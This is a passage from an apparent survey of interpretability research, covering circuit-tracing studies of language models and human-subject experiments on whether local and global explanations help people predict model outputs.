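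The adjusted weights can also improve the explanation of a single prompt. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, reporting preliminary results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and scored the rank of the correct one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so guessing would average 0.5. The score was 0.457 when Claude was given sample texts for each feature, and 0.381 when it was also given the feature's strongest downstream connections. These connections distinguished two features that both responded to "green", since one fed features for naming colours and the other fed features for writing the hexadecimal colour codes used in web pages. The information from many prompts helped, but the score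 was still 0.355 with the best combination of evidence.

### How dense the global connections are

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested whether removing interference would leave a readable diagram of the network, as it should if interference were the only obstacle. They used a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, small enough to measure almost everything. Writing out every connection between its tokens, positions, features and outputs gave about 331 million virtual weights.

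They first confirmed that interference harms the model's predictions. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

They then estimated how much each weight changes the model's outputs and removed those with the least effect. Removing 70% of the weights raised the model's error by 0.01 nats, so the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the error by 0.07 nats, but still left about 50 million of the 331 million weights, even though the model has only one layer.

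A better way of ranking the weights would probably make little difference. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights improved the model's predictions on average. About 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still some eight million weights, nearly three times the model's parameter count. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading global circuits, and that researchers need better units than these features. They note that researchers originally studied one prompt at a time to avoid interference.

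Another approach is to train models that are easier to understand. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. Their circuits are "global rather than datapoint dependent" and are often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. However, the method creates new models rather than explaining existing ones. Turner and colleagues also cite evidence that this sparsity reduces a model's abilities, and a replication in which the small circuits could be unfaithful to the model's computation. According to Neuronpedia (2026), researchers are now trying to explain individual weights in one of these models. They aim to write a short program for each weight that correctly predicts when it matters, which would be a strict test of global understanding for that weight.

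### One task, several circuits

Much research on circuits studies a single task, which is broader than one prompt but narrower than all possible text. A standard example is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the model should answer "Mary". Researchers usually run many such prompts, average the evidence and report one circuit for the task. The average can describe a circuit that no prompt uses. If half of the prompts use connections a, b and c, and the other half use a, d and e, the average shows a at full strength and the other four at half strength.

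Ge and colleagues had noticed subtle differences between the circuits for two versions of the task that differ only in the order of the names. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) examined such differences systematically. They wrote prompts in 15 wordings, each with both orders of the names, and generated 100 examples of each combination, for a total of 3,000. They studied GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

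One study traced a separate circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly. Its method explains the attention patterns that circuit tracing freezes. When an attention head links two tokens, the method uses Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each signal from earlier components contributed to the link. It removes the strongest signals one by one until the link falls below a threshold, then repeats this for the attention heads that produced those signals. It does not trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal, so its circuits are incomplete in a different way from attribution graphs.

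Franco and colleagues compared circuits by treating each as a set of connections, labelled with the signals they carry, and calculating the Jaccard distance between each pair of sets. This distance is one minus the fraction of the pair's distinct elements that appear in both sets. The circuits {a, b, c} and {a, d, e} share one of five elements, so their distance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. They then used these distances to cluster the prompts.

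| Model | What the clusters follow |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | the order of the names, with one clear cluster for each order |
| Pythia-160M | the wording, with many smaller clusters |
| Gemma-2 2B | neither consistently, with a weak tendency to separate by name order |

Even closely related models can organise the same task differently, as GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M do despite their similar size and design. In Gemma, circuits for prompts with the same template were hardly more alike than circuits for any two prompts in the dataset.

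The difference between GPT-2's two clusters has an intelligible cause. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name comes second. Four attention heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a later head, number 9 in layer 9, uses this mark to copy the name to the output. When the correct name comes first, the mark is no use, and the same head relies on more general signs of parallel structure. The signals that reach it in the two cases even point in partly opposite directions, so averaging them would cancel some of what the head responds to. (A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.)

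The first version of the paper, from February 2026, concluded that none of the three models has a single circuit for the task, and warned that averaging may merge distinct mechanisms. A later version drops both statements and says that the circuits are sensitive to prompt format. The milder wording fits the evidence better. The clusters were weaker when the researchers compared only which components or connections took part, and became sharp only when the researchers also compared the signals. Averaging over the task may therefore identify the right attention heads but misdescribe what they do.

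Grouping the circuits into clusters also recovers some of the regularity. Franco and colleagues represented each cluster by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others, so that the representative is a circuit the model used on some prompt, not an average. They found similar regularity in a multilingual model, mGPT, on prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, and more closely related languages had more similar circuits (a correlation of 0.88, though from only six pairs of languages).

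Representative circuits are useful only if one can tell which cluster a new prompt belongs to. This is easy for prompts built from templates, but users don't write their questions from templates, and Gemma's circuits varied with details that the templates did not capture. A circuit for a whole task may also fail to explain a particular answer. To address this problem, *Query Circuits* directly traces the flow of information for one user's question.

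### Combining graphs from several prompts

Most researchers still interpret attribution graphs by hand, which limits how many they can compare. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this work. For each prompt, it gives each MLP neuron a profile of how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. It then groups neurons by the similarity of their profiles, averaged over the prompts where both neurons appear, and language models describe each group.

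The method is designed to preserve signs, which averages of absolute attributions lose. It counts two neurons as similar on a prompt only if both their inputs and their effects on the output agree. With 16 groups, 0.1% of neuron pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering algorithm.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier researchers had found by hand that models first recall Texas and then Austin when answering this question. The automatic method recovered groups for both steps in Llama 3.1 8B. To score a description, they had a language model use it to predict the group's profile, then calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles. For inputs, the automatic descriptions scored 0.77 on average and the human ones 0.78.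 For effects on outputs, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the human ones 0.65.

These scores show that the descriptions summarise the profiles well, but the scoring uses the same prompts that the descriptions come from, so it does not test whether the descriptions hold for new prompts. The problem that the "during" prompts revealed also affects the grouping. Two neurons that do the same job on different prompts and never appear together get a similarity of zero, although the algorithm can still group them if both are similar to a third neuron.

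Pooling graphs over paraphrases of one question is a more modest aim, since the model should be recalling the same fact each time. Friedman and Song (2026) provide a tool for this in *Circuit-Diff* but do not evaluate it. They do test a way of finding the features related to a fact. They edit the model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, and compare the attribution graphs from before and after the edit.

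Over 500 such edits, Friedman and Song found that 94% of the features in the average edited graph counted as newly appeared, although each edit changed only one fact. They therefore measured how much features moved on prompts about other subjects, which the edit should not affect, and counted only changes larger than nearly all of those movements. This reduced the figure to 14%. Graphs of two different prompts will presumably differ even more for reasons unrelated to the question being studied, so any method of pooling them needs a similar control.

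Simplifying even a single graph can hide information. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies circuit tracing to models that generate images, where the same feature can be active at hundreds of positions in a picture. Its graphs typically have about 10,000 nodes. Adding up each feature's contributions over all positions reduces this to about 1,000, but Mazur and colleagues warn that it can hide cancellations. If a feature contributes +3 in one part of the picture and −3 in another, the combined graph shows no contribution. They keep a record of where each feature was active so that readers can check. The same problem can in principle occur in language models, because a feature can be active on many tokens of a text.

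In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged a model's internal state (the residual stream) over a whole turn of a conversation, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages to find features. In one conversation, the model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The usual features, extracted token by token, concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. But when it had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the usual ones. Averaging thus gave a better overview but lost detail, though these results are also preliminary.

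### Whether a model's own explanations predict its other answers

A language model can also explain an answer in words, often by stating a general rule. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether such rules hold for the model's other answers. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they cannot, both answers are correct, but the explanation has led the reader to predict the second one wrongly. Without the explanation, most people would have guessed correctly that a capable model would answer that penguins cannot fly.

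Chen and colleagues generated related questions automatically and checked how often the model's answers matched what its explanation implied. They tested models including GPT-4 on multi-step factual questions and on judging which of two responses is better. The explanations often led to wrong predictions of the model's answers, and the more plausible ones were not more reliable. Newer models may do better, but the second finding is a reason not to judge explanations by how convincing they sound.

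An explanation can also predict a model's answers well and still describe the wrong mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when explaining its answer to 36 + 59, said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. A reader who believed this would predict most of its other sums correctly, because the schoolbook method gives the right answers and the model usually does too. The reader would also expect the model to sometimes drop the carried 1 and answer 85, but the paper's attribution graph contains no carrying step that could fail in this way.

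## Experiments in which people predict a model from local explanations

Even if a set of local explanations contains enough information to work out how a model behaves, people may not manage to do so. Researchers test this with forward simulation, in which people see some of a model's outputs with explanations and then predict its output on new inputs.

### Why researchers ask for predictions

Asking people whether they understand a model is a poor substitute for testing their predictions, though it is easier. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, students rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's behaviour. These ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped them work out what the model would do with an altered input. A display that combined four kinds of explanation was among the highest rated, but it did not clearly improve their predictions.

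Prediction tests can mislead too, so the study took four precautions.

- Nobody saw an explanation of the case they had to predict, since explanations such as SHAP values can give away the output.
- Everyone also made predictions before seeing any explanations, which gave a baseline.
- The model was wrong as often as it was right on the test cases, so knowing the true answer was no help.
- People had to answer every question. Otherwise, explanations that apply to only a few cases could look better than they are.

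The 32 students studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its output on up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made their predictions again. Before they saw the explanations, their accuracy averaged 71% on tabular data about people's incomes and 63% on film reviews. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data but by only 1 point on the reviews, and no other method had a clear effect on either. Even the LIME result is uncertain, because the paper makes 20 comparisons of this kind and finds two significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one.

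*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) let people edit a text and watch the model's prediction and its explanation change. Their predictions on new texts were only slightly better than guessing, and explanations did not improve them. This was true even of a linear model. Enough local explanations would reveal a linear model completely, but a few texts contain only a small part of its vocabulary. People may therefore have had too little information, as well as failing to use what they had.

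*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) tried to separate these two possibilities by replacing the students with a learning algorithm. After training on 16 cases with LIME explanations, the algorithm predicted the income model's output correctly 94% of the time, and after 100 cases it was always right. The students had reached 82%. But the algorithm also received the explanation of each case it had to predict, which the students did not, and a LIME explanation almost reveals the output. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the students missed available information, and we can infer little from it about how well people generalise.

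### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how a crossbow or the tides work until someone asks them to explain. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named this the illusion of explanatory depth, found that people rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how something works. The illusion is stronger for systems with complicated causes than for facts such as the names of capital cities, where people can easily tell whether they know the answer.

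Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether SHAP values produce the same illusion in people without technical training. They proposed two ways this could happen. First, people may turn a few explained cases into a general rule and remember the rule instead of the cases, so that they discover it conflicts with other cases only when they have to spell it out. Second, people who know which features a model uses, and what each one did in some cases, may mistake this for knowing how the model reaches all its predictions. SHAP encourages this mistake because it hides interactions inside a single number for each feature.

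The participants played private lenders on a website where people apply for loans. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, predicted each applicant's risk of default from seven features. Five features had two possible values, one had three and one had four, so only 2⁵ × 3 × 4 = 384 applicants were possible. A table showed 16 applicants at a time, with each feature shaded red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. Participants could load another 16 applicants, or make up an applicant and see the prediction.

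Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part by video call with a supervisor. Another 107, all with degrees, took part online without supervision. Participants rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they thought they also understood individual values and possible interactions. The table gives the average ratings.

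| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online ratings show that the explanations made people feel they understood the model better. In the test, participants then placed each of six applicants in one of five risk ranges and, in two further questions, picked the applicant with the highest or lowest risk out of three. On average, the supervised group got 2.85 of the 8 questions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Their answers about ranges were also closer to the truth than guesses would have been, with an average error of 1.07 ranges for the supervised group and 1.22 for the online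 group. Always choosing the middle range would have given an average error of 1.5.

So people had some idea of how the model behaved, but much less than they thought. After writing their descriptions and taking the test, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before.

The two groups' ratings fell at different stages. In the supervised group, 48% lowered their rating after writing down how the model worked, the pattern Rozenblit and Keil had found. In the online group, ratings did not fall significantly until people saw their results. Chromik and colleagues think that the online group put in too little effort to notice the gaps in their understanding. The online group spent 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 9.8 minutes in the supervised group. But the researchers also recruited the two groups differently, so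 supervision may not fully explain the difference.

The fall in supervised participants' ratings after writing is better evidence of an illusion than the final fall, because anyone who learns that they got three out of eight questions right is likely to lower their rating, whatever made it too high. The online group had already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations, and the explanations raised that rating by only 0.42, so most of their overconfidence may have had nothing to do with SHAP.

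The study also did not test how well people could predict the model without having seen explanations. Participants might have scored above chance just by assuming that a bad credit record makes default more likely. The experiment shows that people who had explored local explanations understood the model poorly, but not whether the explanations had helped or harmed their understanding.

Six of the supervised participants described their thoughts aloud. They tended to start from cases that looked odd and build rules around them. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. All six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some also assumed that a larger value must always push the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it did not. Several of these difficulties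 were problems of scope, because participants could not tell from the explanations which other applicants they applied to.

### Inferring more than an explanation states

The SHAP values in the loan experiment left out interactions, which partly explains what people missed. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues studied how people read completely accurate explanations. They used a logistic regression and a small decision tree, which are simple enough to explain without approximation. The models predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease from up to seven measurements, such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI).

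Each of the 200 online participants worked with one of the two models and saw four kinds of explanation: a global ranking of the features' importance, a chart of how one person's prediction would change with two of the features, a counterfactual, and the model itself. After each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to determine whether one of the statements was true, but not the other.

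When the explanation settled whether a statement was true, 85% of people judged the statement correctly from the chart, 68% from the ranking, 53% from the counterfactual and 50% from the model. People did much worse on statements that the explanation left open. Counterfactuals had the best result, but only 39% of people recognised that they could not infer the answer, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

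One of these statements was that the two features in the chart were the most influential for that person. The chart could not show this, because the software had picked the two features at random from those the model used. People who drew such unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who recognised that the information was missing.

Some of the statements sound true for reasons unrelated to the model. One was that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk of diabetes, which many people would believe without any explanation. The experiment may therefore partly measure how willing people are to set aside what they already know. Xuan and colleagues also used a different disease and a different person for each explanation, to stop people from combining them. Their results therefore concern the misreading of single explanations, and do not show whether reading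 more of them would correct the mistakes. People also misread the importance ranking, which is a global explanation, so global explanations can cause these mistakes too.

Explanations in words can also give people a false idea of what a system can do. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) studied systems that answer questions about pictures and give a reason for each answer. For half the questions, they secretly gave the system a greyscale version of the picture, while the participants saw it in colour. They chose questions that the systems answered correctly in colour but wrongly in greyscale. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the explanations. Everyone rated how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, and how well it understood the scene.

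Explanations raised the ratings of every ability, although the researchers had expected them to reveal that the system could not see colour. For the greyscale items, the average rating for colour recognition was 1.7 to 1.8 out of 5 without explanations and 1.9 to 2.4 with them, depending on the system and the set of pictures. One reason may be that the explanations mentioned colours that the system had guessed from context, such as green for trees.

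Some of the increase was justified, since the system could still make out shapes. Explanations also helped people locate the problem with one system. On one set of pictures, the gap between its ratings for shape and colour widened from 0.4 points to 1.0. The ratings for colour stayed low in every case, so people were hardly convinced. Each participant also saw a mixture of answers from different systems, with and without colour, so nobody had a fair chance to learn what one system could do. Sieker and colleagues measured opinions of a system's abilities but did not test whether people could predict its next answer.

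### Where heat maps helped

The strongest evidence that people can learn something general from local explanations comes from experiments with images. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) showed people five pictures with a classifier's predictions and heat maps, then asked them to predict its output on seven new pictures without heat maps. Each person did this three times and could look back at the examples during the tests.

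Each group of about 30 people saw one type of heat map, except one group that saw none. Using separate groups avoids a weakness of *Evaluating Explainable AI*, where everyone saw the examples without explanations first and may have improved through practice. A control group saw maps of the most eye-catching parts of each picture, computed without the classifier, in case any coloured overlay makes people pay closer attention.

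In the first of three tasks, the classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished the leaves of two plant families that people cannot easily tell apart by shape. The third used two kinds of fox that the classifier often confused. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the pictures were ones that the classifier got wrong. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tasks.

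| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Control | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Gradient × input | 66% | 80% | 57% |

(Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from a network's upper layers, and occlusion covers parts of the picture to see how the output changes.)

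Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad reliably helped people predict the husky classifier, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients reliably helped with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Where a method helped, people must have learned something from at most 15 explained pictures that applied to new ones, because they made their predictions without heat maps.

This was probably not difficult with the huskies, because someone who notices that several heat maps highlight snow has found most of the classifier's rule. The foxes are harder because a heat map shows which part of a picture matters, but not which property of that part. If the map highlights an ear, the classifier might be responding to its shape, colour or size. Colin and colleagues found that heat maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. This supports their explanation,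 but they tested only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways.

They also checked whether the most faithful heat maps were the most useful. They measured faithfulness by deleting the highest-ranked pixels, much as van der Linden and colleagues deleted words. Methods that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and possibly slightly less useful. The ranking of methods by usefulness also changed with the task. The plain gradient was among the least useful maps for the huskies and among the most useful for the leaves, so a developer could not have chosen the best method in advance from either experiment alone.

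In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) looked back on this research and concluded that heat maps are enough to find biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones. He suggests training models to rely on the same things as people, and explaining which concepts a model detects as well as where. His overall verdict, that heat maps do little to help real users understand models, is harsher than the husky results suggest, since the best method there raised accuracy by 21 percentage points.

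### Accurate explanations of a simple rule

Different kinds of heat map differ in appearance as well as accuracy, so comparing them cannot show how much accuracy matters. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied accuracy alone. They generated curves that wandered at random over 200 time points, and added either a peak (class A) or a dip (class B) to a stretch of 30 points. They presented these labels as an AI's decisions, although there was no model.

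A heat map highlighted the stretch of the curve that determined the class. The random part of the curve had peaks and dips of similar size, so people needed the heat map to know where to look. They still had to notice the shape of the curve there to work out the answer. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it only partly overlapped the right stretch. The 200 participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and could see the heat map each time. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

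| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Less accurate explanations generally led to worse predictions. Prediction accuracy was already close to the 50% expected from guessing when the overlap was 70%, and reducing the overlap to 55% made no meaningful difference. The difference in prediction accuracy between 85% and 100% overlap could have been due to chance, so it is unclear whether small errors in an explanation matter.

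Even with perfectly placed highlighting, many people did little better than guessing, although 23 of the 51 in that group got at least 16 of the 20 test questions right. This is surprising because the whole model can be described in one sentence, and people had seen 20 explained examples with feedback. Across all four groups, some people described only the coloured areas and never mentioned the curve, so they may not have understood what the heat map was for.

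Of the 23 people who predicted well, only 12 described the rule correctly, while 9 described a wrong one and 2 gave none. Luck is unlikely to explain their predictions, since a person who guesses gets 16 or more right less than 1% of the time. The 11 who gave no correct description may have learned to link certain shapes with certain answers without being able to say how, much as people recognise faces that they cannot describe. This kind of knowledge is not enough for someone who has to write down how a model works or justify its use to others.

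People's ratings of their own understanding were least informative where the explanations were least accurate. In the group with perfect highlighting, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and those who agreed tended to predict somewhat better. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% agreed, although nobody in these groups got more than 75% of the test questions right, and their ratings had almost no relation to their scores. Users who do not know how accurate an explanation is therefore cannot rely on feeling that they have understood it.

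Every group saw a heat map, so the experiment cannot show whether misplaced highlighting is worse than none. The only error in the heat maps was a shift to one side, whereas real attribution methods can be wrong in many other ways.

### How people read attributions

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studied how people use attributions to predict a model's output. They first listened to 20 students think aloud as they predicted the outputs of models with five features. Some explanations used directional bars to show how strongly each feature pushed towards one class or the other. Others showed only the size of the contributions from features that supported the prediction.

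The students who saw bars with a direction all used the same strategy. They added up the bars, or just the largest ones, and chose the class that had the larger total. Those who saw bars without a direction used three different strategies.

- Some students looked at the features with the largest bars and tried to remember earlier cases with similar values.
- Others used earlier cases to guess the direction of each bar and then added them up.
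- A few matched the pattern of the bars and ignored the values of the features. For example, one decided on a class according to whether acidity had a larger bar than alcohol. This is a mistake, because a feature can be important for opposite reasons in two cases.

Students who saw no explanations picked a few features that seemed to matter in general and ignored the rest. Some students who found the bars confusing went back to doing this.

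The researchers then tested 335 people online with three datasets. Each person had two sessions, each with ten training cases. The test cases came both with and without explanations, so we can tell whether people had learned about the model or were only reading the explanation.

| What people saw | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars with a direction, in training and test | 86% | 95% | 84% |
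| Bars with a direction, in training only | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Bars without a direction, in training and test | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Bars without a direction, in training only | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| No explanations | 68% | 58% | 61% |

The difference was clearest in the forest data, where people correctly predicted the model's output 95% of the time when they could add up the bars for that case. Without the bars, they did no better than people who had never seen an explanation. They had learned to read the display but almost nothing about how the model treats different forests. Testing people only with the explanations in view would have made their understanding look excellent.

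Bin Rawshan and colleagues report a general trend that people who trained with explanations still did significantly better after losing them. The averages lean that way for the income and wine data, but only one of the six comparisons with the group that saw no explanations is statistically significant in their appendix. That comparison is for bars without a direction on the wine data.

They also turned each strategy into a computer model of how a person decides, called CoAX. Most of its strategies rely on memory. A remembered case counts for more if it resembles the new one and if the person saw it recently. If d is the distance between the two cases, t is the time since the person saw the old one, and α sets how much distance matters, the weight of the remembered case is

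e^(−α·d) / √t.

The probability of choosing a class is that class's share of the total weight. Suppose a person remembers two cases that are equally similar to the new one, one in class 1 from a minute ago and one in class 2 from four minutes ago. The older case has half the weight of the newer one, so the person chooses class 1 with probability 2/3. CoAX also drops cases that have faded too far from memory, and in some strategies it compares only a few of the features.

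The researchers estimated each online participant's strategy by finding the one that best fit their answers. Everyone who could see bars with a direction appeared to add them up. When the bars were gone, between 32% and 65% of these people, depending on the dataset, still tried to recall the directions and add them up. The rest relied on a few features that seemed to matter in general. This amounts to averaging over cases mentally, which loses interactions just as a bar chart of average SHAP values does.

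These estimates are indirect, because nobody asked the online participants how they had decided. CoAX assigned higher probabilities to people's actual answers than three standard machine-learning models did. But on a measure that also penalises complexity, a small neural network fitted the answers of people who saw bars with a direction better than CoAX did (21.3 against 25.7; lower is better).

### What short sessions cannot show

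All of these experiments were brief. The image tests took each person 5 to 8 minutes, the test with curves typically took 12, and even the supervised loan study averaged 38 minutes. In most of the experiments, people saw at most a few dozen explained cases. A bank employee who works with the same model for a year might see thousands, and these experiments don't show what that employee would learn.

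Seeing more cases could well help people predict a model. One participant in the loan study said he would understand the model much better if he could do the task again. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran CoAX with up to 13 training cases, the simulated people's predictions without explanations improved as the number of cases rose, then levelled off. The researchers present this as a hypothesis for others to test on real people, and 13 cases is still little experience.

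The participants were mostly students and paid online workers, who had little reason to care how the models worked. People with more at stake might try harder, and people who know the subject might notice when a model does something strange. But expertise could also make predictions worse, because someone with firm ideas about lending can use them to fill in whatever an explanation leaves out. The experiments with curves and leaves used deliberately unfamiliar material, so their results do not show which effect is stronger.

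Many of the models were also unusually simple, with at most seven features in the loan, disease-risk and CoAX experiments and a single rule in the test with curves. People who struggled with these models are unlikely to do better in the same time with one that has hundreds of features. The successes are less likely than the failures to hold for other models, since few models have a rule as easy to spot as a snowy background.

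Long experience with a model also usually gives people less feedback than these experiments do. The online lenders kept their high opinion of their own understanding through the writing task and the test, and lowered it only when they saw how many predictions they had got wrong. In ordinary work, a person usually sees the model's output and its explanation together, without having to predict the output first, so they could use the model for years and never find out that their idea of it is wrong.

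## Experiments comparing local explanations, global explanations and both

In short sessions, people learned little from local explanations that they could apply to new cases. They might do better with a global explanation, or with local explanations linked to a global one. A thorough test would compare four groups: one given no explanation, one given local explanations, one given a global explanation and one given both. Everyone would then predict the model's outputs on new inputs without seeing any explanations. None of the experiments below does all of this, so each answers a narrower question.

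### Predicting a zebra classifier

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) combined TCAV with Integrated Gradients to explain an image classifier through concepts such as "striped" or "horse shape". The method follows the network's internal activity from an uninformative baseline, such as a plain white image, to the picture being explained. A concept's score estimates how much of the change in a class's probability comes from movement in that concept's direction. The scores for one picture are a local explanation, and averaging them over many pictures of zebras gives a global one.

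They then asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether the model would label each of 40 pictures a zebra. Everyone received basic facts about the model, including its accuracy and three sample predictions. The 27 people who received nothing else were right 69% of the time. The 28 who also saw the global explanation were right 65% of the time. The remaining 23, who saw both the global explanation and the local scores for each picture, were right 82% of the time.

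The local scores clearly helped, but people could see them for the pictures they were judging, and such scores can give the answer away. For a cross between a donkey and a zebra, for example, every concept scored zero, and the model did not predict a zebra. In the CoAX experiments, people predicted a forest classifier's output well only while they could see the explanation. People in the zebra experiment were never tested without explanations, so the 82% may mostly reflect how well they read the scores.

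The experiment also had no group with local explanations alone. Some participants said they had used the global scores to decide how much weight to give each local score, so the combination may have helped them, but the experiment cannot confirm this. It does not show that global explanations are useless either. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that judging one picture at a time is an inherently local task, and that many of the pictures were borderline cases. The small drop from 69% to 65% could easily be due to chance, given how many comparisons they made.

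When the model's prediction was wrong, adding explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, which was not statistically significant. Participants wondered whether the list of concepts was complete and whether low scores meant a negative prediction.

### Rules for predicting heart disease

Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, expected global explanations to give patients a better understanding than local ones. They trained small decision trees to predict heart disease and described them in words. The local explanation gave the rule that applied to one patient, such as having an unhealthy weight and drinking more than a set amount. The global explanation listed all the tree's rules for high risk and identified which ones the patient met, so people who saw it received both kinds of explanation.

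Each of 49 online participants saw five patients, one with each type of explanation. They ticked the features they thought influenced the prediction, once before reading the explanation and once after. They also rated the explanation, and the table shows these ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The error is the share of features that people wrongly ticked or wrongly left out after reading.

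| | Local SHAP | Local rule, easy | Local rule, hard | All rules, easy | All rules, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| "I understand how the model would behave for another patient" | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| "Uses more words than required" | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

People made more errors with the global explanations and thought them too long, yet they rated their understanding about as highly as with the local ones. The explanation with which people made the most errors had the highest average rating, although the differences in ratings were not significant.

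The error scores are not quite comparable, however, because the correct answer for a local rule was the set of features in that rule, and for a global explanation it was every feature in the tree. In the paper's example, one patient's rule mentions weight, alcohol, smoking and total cholesterol, while the whole tree also uses HDL cholesterol. Someone who ticked only weight and alcohol would make two errors under the local scoring and three under the global scoring, although HDL cholesterol played no part in that patient's prediction. A person who understood both the tree and the patient's case could therefore lose marks under the global scoring for ticking only the features used in that patient's prediction.

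Wording also caused errors. In some rules, a patient was at high risk "even if" she did not smoke heavily, and in the hard cases almost half or more of the participants left out the features that followed "even if". Many also confused the different measures of cholesterol. The models also varied along with the explanations. Each explanation described a different tree, fitted to patients of a different age range or sex, except that the SHAP explanation and the easy local rule shared a tree.

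In Sivaprasad and colleagues' experiment, a cluster analysis found 16 participants who strongly preferred global explanations, 22 who leaned towards them and 11 who preferred local ones. The researchers conclude that the experiment supports the usefulness of global explanations in healthcare, but it shows only that many people like them. Nobody had to predict the model's output for another patient, so the experiment cannot show whether the people who felt able to do so were right.

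### Improving a feed of research papers

Explanations can also help someone who wants to change a system. In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021) studied a website that uses a linear model, with a weight for each of 15,000 terms, to recommend computer-science papers. The global explanation listed the 80 most influential terms and let users search for the rest. The local explanation of a recommended paper showed two to four terms that had contributed to its score. Users could adjust the weights of the terms they saw.

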